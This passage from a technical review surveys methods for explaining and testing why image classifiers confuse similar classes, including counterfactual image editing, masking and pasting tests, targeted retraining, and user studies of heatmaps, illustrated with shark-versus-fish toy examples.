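A more direct remedy is to allow only changes that an image generator can draw. Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues, in *CDeepEx*, use a generator *G* that turns a short list of numbers *z* into a picture. The method first finds the list $z_0$ whose picture is closest to the original, and saves whatever the generator failed to reproduce so that it can add this back later. Then it looks for the nearest list at which the two classes are equally likely and both are more likely than every other class:

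$$z_e=\arg\min_z \lVert z-z_0\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \log p^{\text{fish}}=\log p^{\text{shark}}>\log p^{s}\ \text{for every other class } s$$

The explanation is the difference between the two pictures. For a handwritten 4, it showed that the digit wasn't a 9 because the gap at the top was open. Feghahati and colleagues also report that it revealed that a network trained to recognise hair colour was detecting eye colour instead. They warn that a classifier may still have other faults when the edit looks sensible, because the edit is only one of many changes that would reverse the label.

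Newer methods mostly use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. To edit a photograph, they add some noise and then remove it step by step, while the classifier's gradient steers the result towards the comparison class. DiME introduced this approach in 2022. It was slow because the classifier had been trained on clean pictures, so DiME had to fully denoise the picture at every step. FastDiME uses a quick estimate of the clean picture instead. ACE starts from an adversarial change and uses a diffusion model to turn it into a visible, meaningful one.

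These methods could alter the whole picture. *Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2024) shows an edit from a jay to a bulbul that changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption, so a viewer can't tell why the label changed. The paper's method, RCSB, repaints only a chosen region, using a model trained to fill in missing parts of pictures. A program can choose the region from a heatmap, or the user can draw it. In one example, adding a tiger's markings to either a cat's paws or its snout was enough to change the label to "tiger".

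A fixed region can be wrong for the change the classifier needs, so *MaskDiME* (Guo, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) recomputes the region from the classifier's gradients at every step. *FiRe* (Zeng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds early stopping, which ends the editing as soon as the comparison class reaches a set probability. This should keep edits small, but the paper tests it only on faces and chest X-rays.

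### The strongest editors so far

The same team's newest method, by Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAR*, works on a compressed version of the picture. It mixes this with 40% noise and then moves back towards a clean picture in 20 steps. At each step, a generative model supplies a direction *v* towards a natural image and the classifier supplies a direction *u* towards the comparison class. If *u* points partly against *v*, CLEAR splits it into a part parallel to *v* and a part at right angles to it, and weakens only the parallel part:

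$$\hat u = u_\perp+(1-\beta)\,u_\parallel,\qquad \beta=\min\!\Big(1,\frac{-\cos(u,v)}{0.5}\Big)$$

With a cosine of −0.25, for example, half of the opposing part remains. Removing all of that part whenever the two directions conflicted made the edits less effective on faces, and keeping all of it made them less realistic.

CLEAR also limits where the classifier can make changes. At each step, it computes a Grad-CAM map for the comparison class, takes the brightest 30%, keeps the largest connected piece and enlarges it slightly. At the end, it restores the original pixels outside this region. Because the region comes from a single-class map, it has the same weakness as those maps.

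The usual test uses a ResNet-50 classifier and three pairs of ImageNet classes, editing pictures of each class toward the other class in its pair. FID measures how much the edited pictures differ as a group from real ones, so lower is better. Similarity compares each edited picture with its original. Sparsity runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when fewer changes are enough to shift the classifier's decision. Each cell gives the results for sorrel horse and zebra, then Persian and Egyptian cat, then cougar and cheetah.

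| Method | FID | Similarity | Sparsity | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 222.9 / 322.8 / 268.2 | 0.19 / 0.44 / 0.11 | −0.31 / −0.05 / −0.16 | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| RCSB | 8.0 / 23.0 / 17.2 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.74 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 94.7% / 100% / 100% |
| MaskDiME | 32.5 / 36.2 / 37.4 | 0.94 / 0.87 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.89 / 0.92 | 99.7% / 100% / 100% |
| CLEAR | 24.3 / 26.7 / 21.6 | 0.96 / 0.98 / 0.96 | 0.77 / 0.82 / 0.84 | 99.9% / 100% / 100% |

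RCSB has the best FID for every pair, but it edited only 10% of each picture, and unchanged pixels improve the score. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this bias, which can be large. When Sobieski and colleagues enlarged the region from 20% to 30% without changing other settings, RCSB's FID rose from 9.5 to 13.0 for the horses and zebras, from 31.3 to 41.1 for the domestic cats and from 23.4 to 30.2 for the wild cats. At 30%, the share that CLEAR starts from, RCSB beats CLEAR only on horses and zebras. CLEAR is probably the strongest all-round editor, and on faces it ran 2.5 times as fast as MaskDiME. But RCSB's hand-drawn regions may be more useful for explaining a particular error, because the analyst can ask about one part of the animal at a time.

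### When a realistic edit misleads

A realistic edit can mislead too, because a generator adds features that usually appear together in its training pictures. If those show sharks in open water and other fish near reefs, an edit from shark to fish may add a reef even though the classifier ignores reefs. Viewers who already suspect that the classifier relies on the background will take this as confirmation. An edit can also hide the real cause if the classifier relies on a faint texture that the generator can't draw, because the edit will change something else instead.

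Restricting the edit to a region helps only partly. Sobieski and colleagues argue that it allows causal conclusions because nothing outside the region changes. A successful edit does show that repainting the region changed the label, but not that the original label depended on that region. They also edited randomly shaped regions covering 10–20% of the picture. The label still changed in 88% to 97% of cases, although these regions often missed the pixels that mattered most. If editing almost any region can change the label, a successful edit in one region gives little evidence about what caused the original error.

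| Method | Protection against invisible patterns | What can still go wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pertinent negatives | Autoencoder penalty | A weak penalty lets noise through | Look at the added pixels alone |
| Region swapping | Copies features from a real picture | Parts don't match, or the mixture is impossible | Paste the patch into the photograph and rerun the classifier |
| SCOUT | Changes no pixels | The difference may not affect the label | Edit the highlighted region |
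| Paired maps | Shows changes in the maps, not the pixels | The maps may reflect an adversarial pattern | Compare with maps of real pictures of the comparison class |
| CDeepEx | Searches only what the generator can draw | The generator changes linked features together | Undo each visible change separately |
| Diffusion editing | Noise removal, often within a region | The generator adds details, or almost any region works | Run it without the classifier's guidance, and try other regions |

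Running a diffusion editor without the classifier's guidance shows which changes come from the generator alone. It also helps to ask someone who doesn't know the labels what changed in each edited picture. If they can't see a difference but the classifier's label has changed, the edit is adversarial.

### What a shark edit could show

None of the three ImageNet pairs includes a shark, and the closest published example may be RCSB's edit of a tench into a goldfish, which mainly changed colour and texture. Suppose an editor changes a classifier's correct "shark" label to "fish" by covering the skin behind the shark's head with scales, leaving the gill slits alone. A second classifier might change its label only if the gill slits are removed. A heatmap of the margin could be bright in the same place for both classifiers, but the edits would show that one responds to added scales and the other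 to missing gill slits, and roughly how much change each one needs.

An edit meant to explain an error should run the other way, from the mislabelled shark towards "shark". This shark's fins are outside the frame, and these editors can't extend the picture, so they would have to draw a fin inside it or strengthen other shark features. Suppose the edit raises the fin value from 0 to 0.8 and adds more blue water, raising the water value from 0.5 to 1.0. The margin falls from +0.75 to −0.44, and the label becomes "shark". Restoring only the original water leaves the margin at −0.29, so the label stays "shark". Removing the new fin but keeping the extra water brings the margin back to +0.60 and the label back to "fish", so the edit worked because of the fin and didn't need the extra water.

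## Testing whether the suspected cause produced the error

A comparative heatmap, a list of concept shares or a generated edit gives the analyst a suspected cause. To find out whether it really produced the error, the analyst has to change it, keep everything else the same and see what the classifier does. A full test has six steps:

1. State the suspected cause and what should happen if it is the right one.
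2. Mask the cause in the picture and record the scores of both classes.
3. Mask an equal area elsewhere as a control.
4. Paste the suspected region into pictures that the classifier labels correctly, and see whether they move towards the same error.
5. Repeat this on many errors between the same two classes.
6. Change the training data or the network to remove the cause, and count the errors again on new pictures.

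In the toy picture of a large shark beside a small fish, "fish" won by 0.8 points and scales had by far the largest share of that margin. The small fish is therefore the suspect. Suppose the analyst paints over three different areas, one at a time:

| Picture | Fish logit | Shark logit | Margin, fish minus shark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.9 | 6.1 | +0.8 |
| Small fish painted out | 4.5 | 5.9 | −1.4 |
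| Equal patch of water painted over | 6.8 | 5.9 | +0.9 |
| Most of the shark's flank painted over | 4.7 | 4.1 | +0.6 |

Painting out the small fish reverses the answer, and painting over the water doesn't. The last row shows why both scores matter. Covering the flank lowers the fish logit by 2.2, almost as much as painting out the small fish does, but it also lowers the shark logit by 2.0, so the margin hardly moves. (Finer-CAM's relative drop counts both classes for the same reason.)

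An analyst can mask the region to test whether this particular error depended on it. Before changing the training data, the analyst also needs to know whether the region makes the same error more likely in other pictures, and can test this by pasting it into them.

### A shark, a seal and a boat

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, carried out most of these steps on a real photograph of a great white shark with a seal and a boat. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet had labelled it "killer whale". Their heatmap highlighted the seal and the boat, while Grad-CAM's map for "killer whale" highlighted the shark.

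The most obvious explanation was that the network had confused the seal with a killer whale. Masking the seal lowered the probability of "killer whale" and raised that of "great white shark", but the label stayed wrong. Masking all the areas that the researchers' map highlighted most strongly changed the label to "great white shark". Extending the mask to the fainter highlights raised the probability of "great white shark" further.

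As controls, they masked a person and a stretch of water that the map had not highlighted. Both masks made "killer whale" more probable than in the original picture. This strengthens the evidence that the highlighted areas caused the error, because covering part of the picture doesn't by itself seem to favour "shark".

They also copied the seal and the boat into 40 other photographs of great white sharks that the network had labelled correctly. The probability of "killer whale" rose in 39 of them, by 3.75% on average. This is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the effect is small, so something else in the original picture probably contributed to the error. Pasting in any foreign patch might also take some probability away from the correct class. A neutral patch of sea and sky of the same size would have measured this effect, but the researchers don't report trying one.

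Levin and colleagues suggest that the network may associate the combination of a sea creature and a man-made structure with killer whales, since many of ImageNet's killer whales appear near structures that resemble the boat. They support this with example pictures, but counting such structures in the training pictures of both classes would be a stronger check.

### Starting from the filters

Their heatmap differs from the earlier ones because it starts from the network's filters. For a picture *x* with the correct label *y*, the method computes the training loss $\mathcal{L}$ and its gradient with respect to every weight $\theta_i$. The size of the gradient shows how much a small change to that weight would change the loss. The method then averages these sizes over the set $\alpha_k$ of weights that make up filter *k*:

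$$\bar s_k = \frac{1}{|\alpha_k|}\sum_{i\in\alpha_k}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x,y)}{\partial\theta_i}\right|$$

Filters in early layers get high values on almost every picture, so the next step compares each filter with its own usual value:

$$\hat s_k = \frac{\bar s_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of the filter's value over the validation pictures. If a filter has a mean of 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.005, a value of 0.04 on the shark picture gives it a score of 4.

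As in the method of Prabhushankar and colleagues, the gradient of this loss compares the correct class with its most likely rivals, so the analyst doesn't have to specify them. However, the filter scores ignore the gradient's sign, so a high score shows that the error is sensitive to a filter, but not whether the filter favoured the correct class or a rival.

To find which pixels drive the ten highest-scoring filters, the researchers multiply those filters' scores by 100 and compute how strongly each pixel affects the distance between the real list of scores and this exaggerated one. In the shark picture, masking the pixels with the strongest effect lowered the ten filters' scores by up to 80%. This confirms that the method identified the right pixels for those filters, but not that the filters matter for errors.

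To test whether the highest-scoring filters cause errors, Levin and colleagues took every ImageNet validation picture that the ResNet-50 had misclassified and switched filters off by setting their weights to zero. Switching off the 100 highest-scoring filters lowered the wrong class's probability by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for 100 random filters and no effect for the lowest-scoring ones, so the highest-scoring filters clearly contribute to errors. But switching them off seldom corrected the label. It did so for at most 12% of the pictures, with about 30 filters off. Switching off more corrected fewer pictures, probably because the network also needs some of these filters to recognise the correct class.

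In another test, they trained the model for one small step on a single misclassified picture, changing only the filters that scored highest for that picture. Of the ten errors in a separate test set with the most similar filter scores, this corrected more than the same step did when it changed random or low-scoring filters. Similar errors mostly involved the same two classes, in either direction. One group contained beagles and basset hounds photographed from above or without their legs in view, which hides the difference in leg length between the breeds. An analyst can use groups like this as a source of pictures for the fifth step.

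The researchers also ran a masking test on many pictures. They trained a ResNet-50 on half of ImageNet's training set and collected its errors on the other half. In each misclassified picture, they masked the most strongly highlighted areas outside the box around the labelled object. On average, the probability of the correct class rose and that of the wrong class fell (p < 0.05 for both). Masking the same number of random pixels outside the box changed neither probability significantly (p = 0.854 and p = 0.695).

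Areas outside the labelled object contribute to errors in general, though the p-values don't measure how much. Random pixels are also a weak control if the highlighted pixels form larger patches, because masking scattered single pixels hides very little. Moving the same mask to another part of the background would be a fairer comparison.

### Features that accompany many errors

Starting from a whole class is another way to find a cause that applies to more than one picture. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues look for features whose presence or absence raises a class's error rate. They take the features from a second network, trained to resist adversarial changes, because people find its features easier to interpret. For each class, a program picks the features that are most informative about whether the classifier was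 right and uses them to build a small decision tree.

For example, a ResNet-50 mislabelled 30.9% of all purses, but 41.8% of those where the feature for a buckle was weak. This group contained 64% of the errors on purses, so the error rate for the other purses was about 21%, half that of the group.

Singla and colleagues describe their analysis as correlational. Purses without a visible buckle may also be softer or partly hidden, and the classifier may not use the identified features, because they come from a different network. Masking the buckles on correctly labelled purses would test whether a missing buckle causes the error. The method also groups all errors on a class together. An analyst studying sharks labelled as fish should compare them with correctly labelled sharks and leave out sharks labelled as dolphins.

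### What can mislead a masking test

Masking part of a picture hides content, but the mask itself can also change the classifier's prediction. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), a ResNet-50 correctly classified a flatworm until the researchers blacked out some patches. It then predicted "crossword", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which patches they blacked out. Even hiding the least important patches produced a wrong prediction. With a quarter of the picture hidden, the network's predictions generally had little to do with what was still visible.

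The fill colour of a mask can also favour one of the two classes being compared. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that a ResNet-50 often labelled a prairie grouse "black grouse" when they blacked out the bird. Killer whales are mostly black, so a black mask on a shark picture might similarly push a classifier towards "killer whale". The shape of a mask matters too, because a black mask shaped like sunglasses still looks like sunglasses. To measure the effect of shape, the researchers cut each mask into four pieces and moved them to the opposite corners of the picture. This kept the colour and area the same but destroyed the outline.

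The simplest precaution is to repeat the test with several fills, such as grey, a blur and the surrounding colour, and to rely only on results that agree. There are also better ways to hide a region:

- In a vision transformer, the analyst can leave out the tokens for the hidden patches, as Jain and colleagues did, so no fill is necessary.
- For convolutional networks, Balasubramanian and Feizi apply the mask again at every layer and fill the edge of the gap with the average of neighbouring values. A ResNet-50 kept an accuracy above 70% with up to half of each picture hidden this way.
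- An image generator can fill the gap realistically, but it may draw the hidden feature again, such as a new snout where it had covered a dog's snout.

Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, correct the classifier's outputs instead. In their example, a vision transformer correctly detected a brain tumour, but masking irrelevant parts of the scan changed its prediction to "healthy", even though the tumour was still visible. They fit a linear correction to the logits so that predictions for randomly masked images match those for the complete images. This takes little compute, but it may hide real effects. A random mask sometimes covers the evidence for a prediction, and the prediction should then change, but the correction is fitted to prevent that too. For 1,000 classes, the full version has about a million parameters, and Sridhar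 and colleagues recommend a simpler version when there are many classes.

Pasting also produces pictures unlike the training data. A pasted seal may have hard edges or the wrong lighting, or it may be in the sky. The analyst should paste the seal where a seal could be, and paste a control patch with the same kind of edges in the same place.

Even a perfect mask can miss a cause if another cause is enough to produce the error. Suppose a shark picture contains a seal and a boat, and the analyst masks each of them separately and then both together. These invented margins, killer whale minus great white shark, show two possible results:

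| Masked | If the effects add up | If either object is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Seal | +0.4 | +0.9 |
| Boat | +0.3 | +0.9 |
| Seal and boat | −0.3 | −0.8 |

In both columns, the label changes only when the analyst masks both objects. Someone who masked one object at a time and looked only at the labels would wrongly conclude that neither object contributed to the error. In the real picture, masking the seal alone lowered the probability of "killer whale", which fits the first column better. But Levin and colleagues don't report masking the boat alone, so it isn't clear how much of the error was due to the boat.

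A cause may also be real but apply to only one picture. Suppose 10 of the 26 sharks that the toy classifier labelled as fish have a small fish nearby, and that painting it out corrects seven of the 10, while painting over an equal patch of water corrects one. The small fish then explains about six of the 26 errors, and most of the others need a different explanation. Painting over water can correct an error because errors between similar classes often have narrow margins, so almost any change will reverse a few of them. The analyst should run this test on errors other than the ones that suggested the cause, because the cause was likely to fit those already.

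### Repairing the confusion and measuring again

If the small fish does cause errors, training on more pictures of sharks beside small fish, all labelled "shark", should reduce them. When such pictures are rare, the analyst can generate them. *SafeFix* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) edits real training pictures to show an attribute that is rare in the training set and often leads to errors. A vision-language model discards edits that don't show the attribute or no longer fit the label. After retraining, the researchers measure accuracy on pictures with the attribute and on the whole validation set. They worked with attributes such as hair colour, not pairs of classes, but the same procedure would suit the shark pictures.

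The proper comparison for a network retrained with extra shark pictures that show small fish is one retrained with the same number of extra shark pictures that show none. Extra shark pictures of any kind may make the network label more pictures as sharks. The number of sharks labelled as fish could then fall from 26 to 15 while the number of fish labelled as sharks rises from 9 to 20, leaving the total at 35 errors.

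Three studies from 2026 tried to repair confusions between particular classes. *Confusion-Adaptive Margin Learning for Handwritten Letter Recognition* (Nouri, 2026) used a preliminary network and a separate set of pictures to find the eight most confused pairs of letters, such as I and L. It then added a penalty during training that pushed the two letters of each pair apart. Choosing the pairs from the final test pictures would have made the test unfair, because the repair would have been fitted to the errors in that test.

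In *Why Does It Look There?*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026; not the DiffCAM team) looked for visual patterns whose association switches between two classes during training. For cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, the most influential pattern was an edge between black and orange areas. They trained the network further, first without the cat and dog pictures that showed this pattern and then with all the pictures. In *RepTran*, Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) changed 472 weights in the last block of a vision transformer, using a search program to look for values that would correct one kind of error without spoiling correct answers.

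| Study | Confused classes | Confusions without and with repair | Accuracy without and with repair | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouri | Eight pairs of letters | 614 and 605 | 95.63% and 95.67% | 116 |
| Li and colleagues | Cats and dogs | 261 and 239 | 81.4% and 84.0% | Not reported |
| Ishimoto and colleagues | Most frequent one-way confusion in CIFAR-100 | 21 and 1 | 91.2% and not reported | About 80 |

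In the first two studies, the network "without repair" got the same training except for the repair. Nouri's method corrected 124 errors and introduced 116 new ones, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.65). Confusions between I and L fell from 344 to 334, but those between G and Q rose from 137 to 145. Knowing which classes a network confuses was evidently not enough to fix the confusions.

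The result for cats and dogs looks better but is uncertain. Averaged over five runs, there were 23 fewer confusions with the repair, but the standard deviation was 31 without it and 22 with it, so the difference could be due to chance. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, or about 260 of CIFAR-10's 10,000 test pictures. Only about 23 of those came from fewer confusions between cats and dogs, so most of the gain must have come from fixing other errors, which the black and orange edge doesn't explain. Removing an equal number of random cats and dogs would have been a useful control.

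The repair by Ishimoto and colleagues reduced the confusion by far the most, correcting 95% of the 21 test errors on average. They report that it also made 0.9% of the previously correct answers wrong. The network had been right on about 9,118 of 10,000 test pictures, so the repair introduced about 82 new errors, roughly four for each one it corrected. Unless it also corrected other errors, overall accuracy fell by about 0.6 points. The repair also doesn't confirm any visual cause, because the search could make any change to the weights that reduced the errors.

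A high repair rate can also be misleading because the analyst selected pictures that the first network got wrong, and almost any retraining will correct some of them. *When Repair Accuracy Misleads* (2026), a study of a vision-language model trained on its own failures, uses three checks that could be adapted to classifiers. The first counts the correct answers that became wrong. The second trains on randomly chosen examples instead of failures, and the third replaces each picture with a black one to measure how often the model answers correctly without it.

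After a successful repair, the analyst should repeat the masking test on the new network. In the toy picture, painting out the small fish moved the margin by 2.2 points. If the new training pictures removed the network's dependence on small fish, painting them out should now hardly move the margin. If the margin still moves by about 2 points, the errors fell for some other reason.

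## How the explanations are scored and whether they help people

Masking, pasting and retraining test one explanation at a time. Researchers compare explanation methods by scoring heatmaps automatically over thousands of pictures, and some also test whether the heatmaps help people. Few of these tests involve cases where a classifier confuses similar classes.

### What the common scores measure

The deletion score from the Finer-CAM tests is the area under a deletion curve, which plots a class's probability as a program hides more of the picture. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), for example, first hides the 10% of pixels that are brightest on the saliency map, then continues in steps of 10% up to 90%. Insertion instead adds pixels, starting with the brightest.

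Both scores track a single class, so they can't show whether a map separates that class from a similar one. Suppose the shark with the scaly glint from the toy example swims past a reef, and the network has a class "coral reef" instead of "dolphin". The "coral reef" logit is 3.0 and doesn't depend on fins or scales.

| Hidden | Fish | Shark | Coral reef | Margin, fish minus shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
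| Nothing | 52% | 31% | 17% | +0.5 |
| Fins | 25% | 15% | 60% | +0.5 |
| Scales | 20% | 59% | 22% | −1.1 |

Hiding the fins lowers the fish probability almost as much as hiding the scales does, so a map that highlights the fins would score nearly as well on the deletion test as one that highlights the scales. But hiding the fins doesn't change the margin between fish and shark, and the fish probability falls only because the reef probability rises.

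Researchers use insertion and deletion scores even for contrastive maps. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) reports them while explaining errors such as a cactus wren labelled as a roadrunner. Like other masking tests, these scores can depend on the fill, and different versions of them can disagree, as Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* The fill may matter less when ranking explanation methods, since Elisha and colleagues found the same trends with black, blur and noise.

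The pointing game checks whether the brightest point of the map lies on the labelled object, and overlap scores compare the highlighted area with a box or outline around that object. Both use the same target for every network, whatever features the network uses. In the toy picture, the fins and the glint are both on the shark, so a map highlighting either would pass. These scores can also reject a correct map. The seal and the boat contributed to the error that Levin and colleagues studied, but a map brightest on the seal would have failed the pointing game because the labelled object was the shark.

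Wang and Vasconcelos scored SCOUT by its overlap with labelled parts. This measure is closer to what an error analyst needs because it counts only parts that differ between the two species. But they defined a difference so broadly that 80% of all combinations of a part and a pair of species counted as different. For randomly paired species, a part chosen at random would therefore be right about 80% of the time. On such pairs, with VGG-16, SCOUT scored 84% and the region-swapping method scored 76%. Results for similar species are more informative because fewer of their parts differ.

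### Scores that reward contrast

Several scores follow both classes, among them Finer-CAM's relative drop and the relative probability in Wang and Wang's blurring test. Elisha and colleagues propose another for the predicted class *A* and *B*, the highest-scoring of the classes similar to it:

$$\mathrm{CCS}=\mathrm{AUC}_\alpha\big[\,p^A(x_\alpha)-p^B(x_\alpha)\,\big]$$

Here $x_\alpha$ is the picture after the program has hidden the share $\alpha$ where the map of evidence for *B* over *A* is brightest. AUC is the area under the curve as $\alpha$ grows. If the map is correct, hiding that evidence lowers the score for *B* more than the score for *A*, so the gap between them widens. In the toy picture with the reef, hiding the gill slits, the real evidence for shark over fish, widens the gap between fish and shark from 20 percentage points to 55.

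The earlier scores of Xie and colleagues multiply probabilities, which can penalise a good map when the rival class started with a low probability. Elisha and colleagues prefer to use the difference between probabilities. But unlike the logit margin, this difference also depends on the other classes, so hiding the fins shrinks the gap from 20 points to 10.

All these scores favour contrastive methods by construction, because a margin map highlights whatever moves the margin and the score measures how far the margin moves. The scores can show whether a contrastive method works as intended, and they can rank contrastive methods against each other. A win over ordinary Grad-CAM is weak evidence, because ordinary Grad-CAM is designed to explain a single class rather than the difference between two. Elisha and colleagues avoid this particular unfairness by adapting every method to what each score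 measures, so their results compare contrastive Grad-CAM with contrastive versions of other methods.

Integrated iterated attributions, a method that three of the four researchers had helped to develop, came first on their new scores but only third on one of the older contrastive scores. They took this as a sign that the older score was faulty, because the method's maps looked focused and contrastive. That reasoning is circular if the new scores are then used to show that the method is good. Artificial pictures offer a more independent check, because their designer decides which feature separates two classes. Even then, as Baer and colleagues note, a network with high accuracy may not have learned the intended feature.

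### Beating the average but not the strongest competitor

In *Beyond Mean Foils*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) audited cluster-based concept importance on CLIP, an image-and-text model. The method groups an image's patches into eight regions by feature similarity, hides each region in turn and selects the one whose removal lowers the target class's score most. They checked whether hiding the selected region lowers any other class's score even more.

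Suppose the target is "shark", the only other classes are "fish" and "dolphin", and the method has found these two regions, among others:

| Hidden region | Drop in shark score | Drop in fish score | Drop in dolphin score | Shark's drop minus the average of the others | Shark's drop minus the largest of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fins | 1.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Gill slits | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |

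The method selects the fins because hiding them lowers the "shark" score the most. The fins are on the shark, and they matter more to "shark" than to the average competitor, so they pass both usual checks. But they matter even more to "fish", so they can't explain why "shark" would beat "fish". This doesn't show up in the average because "dolphin" hardly depends on the fins. Mean contrast has the same weakness.

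Liu and colleagues ran the test on 27,708 photographs from COCO and 1,943 from PASCAL VOC, two collections with labelled objects. They kept a selected region if it passed both checks, with at least half of it inside the target's box and a larger drop for the target than for the average competitor. The table shows how many of these then failed against the strongest competitor.

| Collection and CLIP version | All competitors | Without competitors labelled as present | Same number of competitors removed at random |
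|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 16-pixel patches | 64.4% | 63.2% | 64.1% |
| COCO, 32-pixel patches | 64.8% | 63.6% | 64.5% |
| VOC, 16-pixel patches | 42.3% | 40.9% | 41.5% |
| VOC, 32-pixel patches | 41.1% | 39.7% | 40.2% |

Few of the failures seem to occur because the region also covered part of another object. Removing every competitor that the annotators had labelled as present barely changed the failure rates, and on VOC, removing competitors at random would have produced much of that small change.

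The failure rates depend on how strict the test is. Each target has 79 competitors in COCO and 19 in VOC, which probably explains some of the difference between their rates, since more competitors mean more chances for one to drop further than the target. A tiny difference also counts as a failure. When Liu and colleagues counted only cases where a competitor lost at least 0.5 logits more than the target, the rates fell to 35–36% on COCO and 12–14% on VOC. A difference of 0.5 logits changes the ratio between two probabilities by a factor of about 1.65, so the remaining failures are substantial.

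Choosing a different region seldom helped. In 92–94% of the failures on COCO and 69–73% on VOC, none of the eight regions passed. Most of the regions that did pass lowered the target's score noticeably less than the original choice did, as the gill slits do in the example. When the researchers allowed a loss of no more than 0.02 logits, they could repair fewer than 1% of the failures.

The audit is stricter than necessary for analysing a known error. Its strongest competitor is the class whose score drops most when the region is removed, even if that class was never a plausible answer. An analyst who wants to know why a shark was labelled "fish" needs only the results for those two classes, but a paper that reports only the average competitor omits that comparison.

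### Whether better scores mean better understanding

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps for images and found that automatic scores typically diverge from how much the maps help people, so a better score is not a reliable sign of a more helpful map.

Baer and colleagues tested the link directly by varying how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people graphs of artificial time series, which a simulated classifier had sorted into two classes. The highlighted stretch of each graph overlapped the stretch that decided the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds, participants predicted the classifier's answers. They did worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with perfect explanations,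 only some participants predicted well above chance, and some of those who did described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier had used.

The researchers chose graphs because people can't rely on what they already know to interpret them, so the result may not apply to photographs. If it does, improvements as small as Finer-CAM's may make no difference to the person looking at the map.

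### Trust in wrong predictions

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 participants each. In one task, participants saw a picture with one prediction and its explanation, and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw four possible classes, each with a heatmap but no name, and had to pick the correct one. Leaving out the names kept participants from relying on what they already knew, and most people can't name bird species anyway. The table gives the results for Grad-CAM.

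| Pictures | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class chosen, network right | Correct class chosen, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 51.2% | 30.0% |

Participants believed wrong predictions about birds nearly as often as right ones. When the network was wrong, participants comparing the four maps did little or no better than the 25% expected from guessing. An analyst comparing the fish map with the shark map faces a similar task.

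In these studies, people trusted wrong predictions while looking at heatmaps. Williamson and colleagues cite the studies as evidence that visual explanations can increase trust in a wrong model, but no group judged the predictions without heatmaps, so the studies don't show that the heatmaps increased trust.

For Grad-CAM, Kim and colleagues also compared participants' answers with the pointing game and two similar scores, which measure how well a map locates the object. These scores had almost no correlation with participants' confidence in the prediction. Telling participants the true label of an ImageNet picture slightly lowered their accuracy, perhaps because they then preferred maps that covered the named object.

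### Predicting the errors of a network

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) comes closer to error analysis. The researchers chose the kit fox and the red fox because a network often confused them, so they could show participants equal numbers of right and wrong predictions. Participants studied examples and then tried to predict the network's answers. According to Müller, heatmaps didn't help them with the foxes. In the same study, heatmaps did help when the network relied on a misleading cue and when it correctly told apart two similar kinds of leaf, so the similarity between the foxes doesn't explain the problem on its own.

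Heatmaps did not help people in any of the three studies Müller found on why networks misclassify pictures. In Shen and Huang's study, heatmaps made people worse at identifying the wrong label when the classes looked similar. Müller suspects that the maps for right and wrong predictions were too similar to be useful. These results come from ordinary heatmaps, and a contrastive map might do better when classes look alike.

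Results across the wider literature are mixed. Of the 47 studies that compared heatmaps with no explanation, 55% reported some benefit, 70% some null result and 30% some harm (one study can report all three). These counts don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of all the studies reported statistical tests. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), which covers the fox experiment and two related ones with 1,150 participants in total, reports that people were worse at predicting the network's answers when shown maps computed without reference to it than when shown no map.

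### Teaching people to tell birds apart

Most experiments with contrastive explanations test whether people can learn the difference between two classes. Goyal and colleagues taught 26 machine learning graduate students to distinguish pairs of bird species. Each session had nine training pictures and five test pictures. After a wrong answer in training, some students saw the matching regions from the swapping method, some saw a Grad-CAM map, and others learned only that they were wrong.

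Students scored 78.8% on the test pictures with the contrastive explanations, 74.3% with Grad-CAM and 71.1% without explanations. The confidence level for the advantage over no explanation was 87%, short of the usual 95%. For the advantage over Grad-CAM it was only 51%, so the experiment gives practically no evidence that contrasting the classes helped.

Wang and Vasconcelos got a much larger effect with SCOUT. Students had to tell a hooded warbler from a Kentucky warbler, and before training they all chose "don't know" for every picture. One group then studied ten pairs of pictures in which only the highlighted regions were bright. That group went on to classify 95% of the test pictures correctly, compared with 77% for students who had seen the whole pictures and 60% for those who had seen random regions. The highlighted regions evidently helped, but the study tested only one pair of species,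 and no group saw ordinary heatmaps. Müller found that ordinary heatmaps also helped people learn categories, so the gain may not have come from contrasting the two species.

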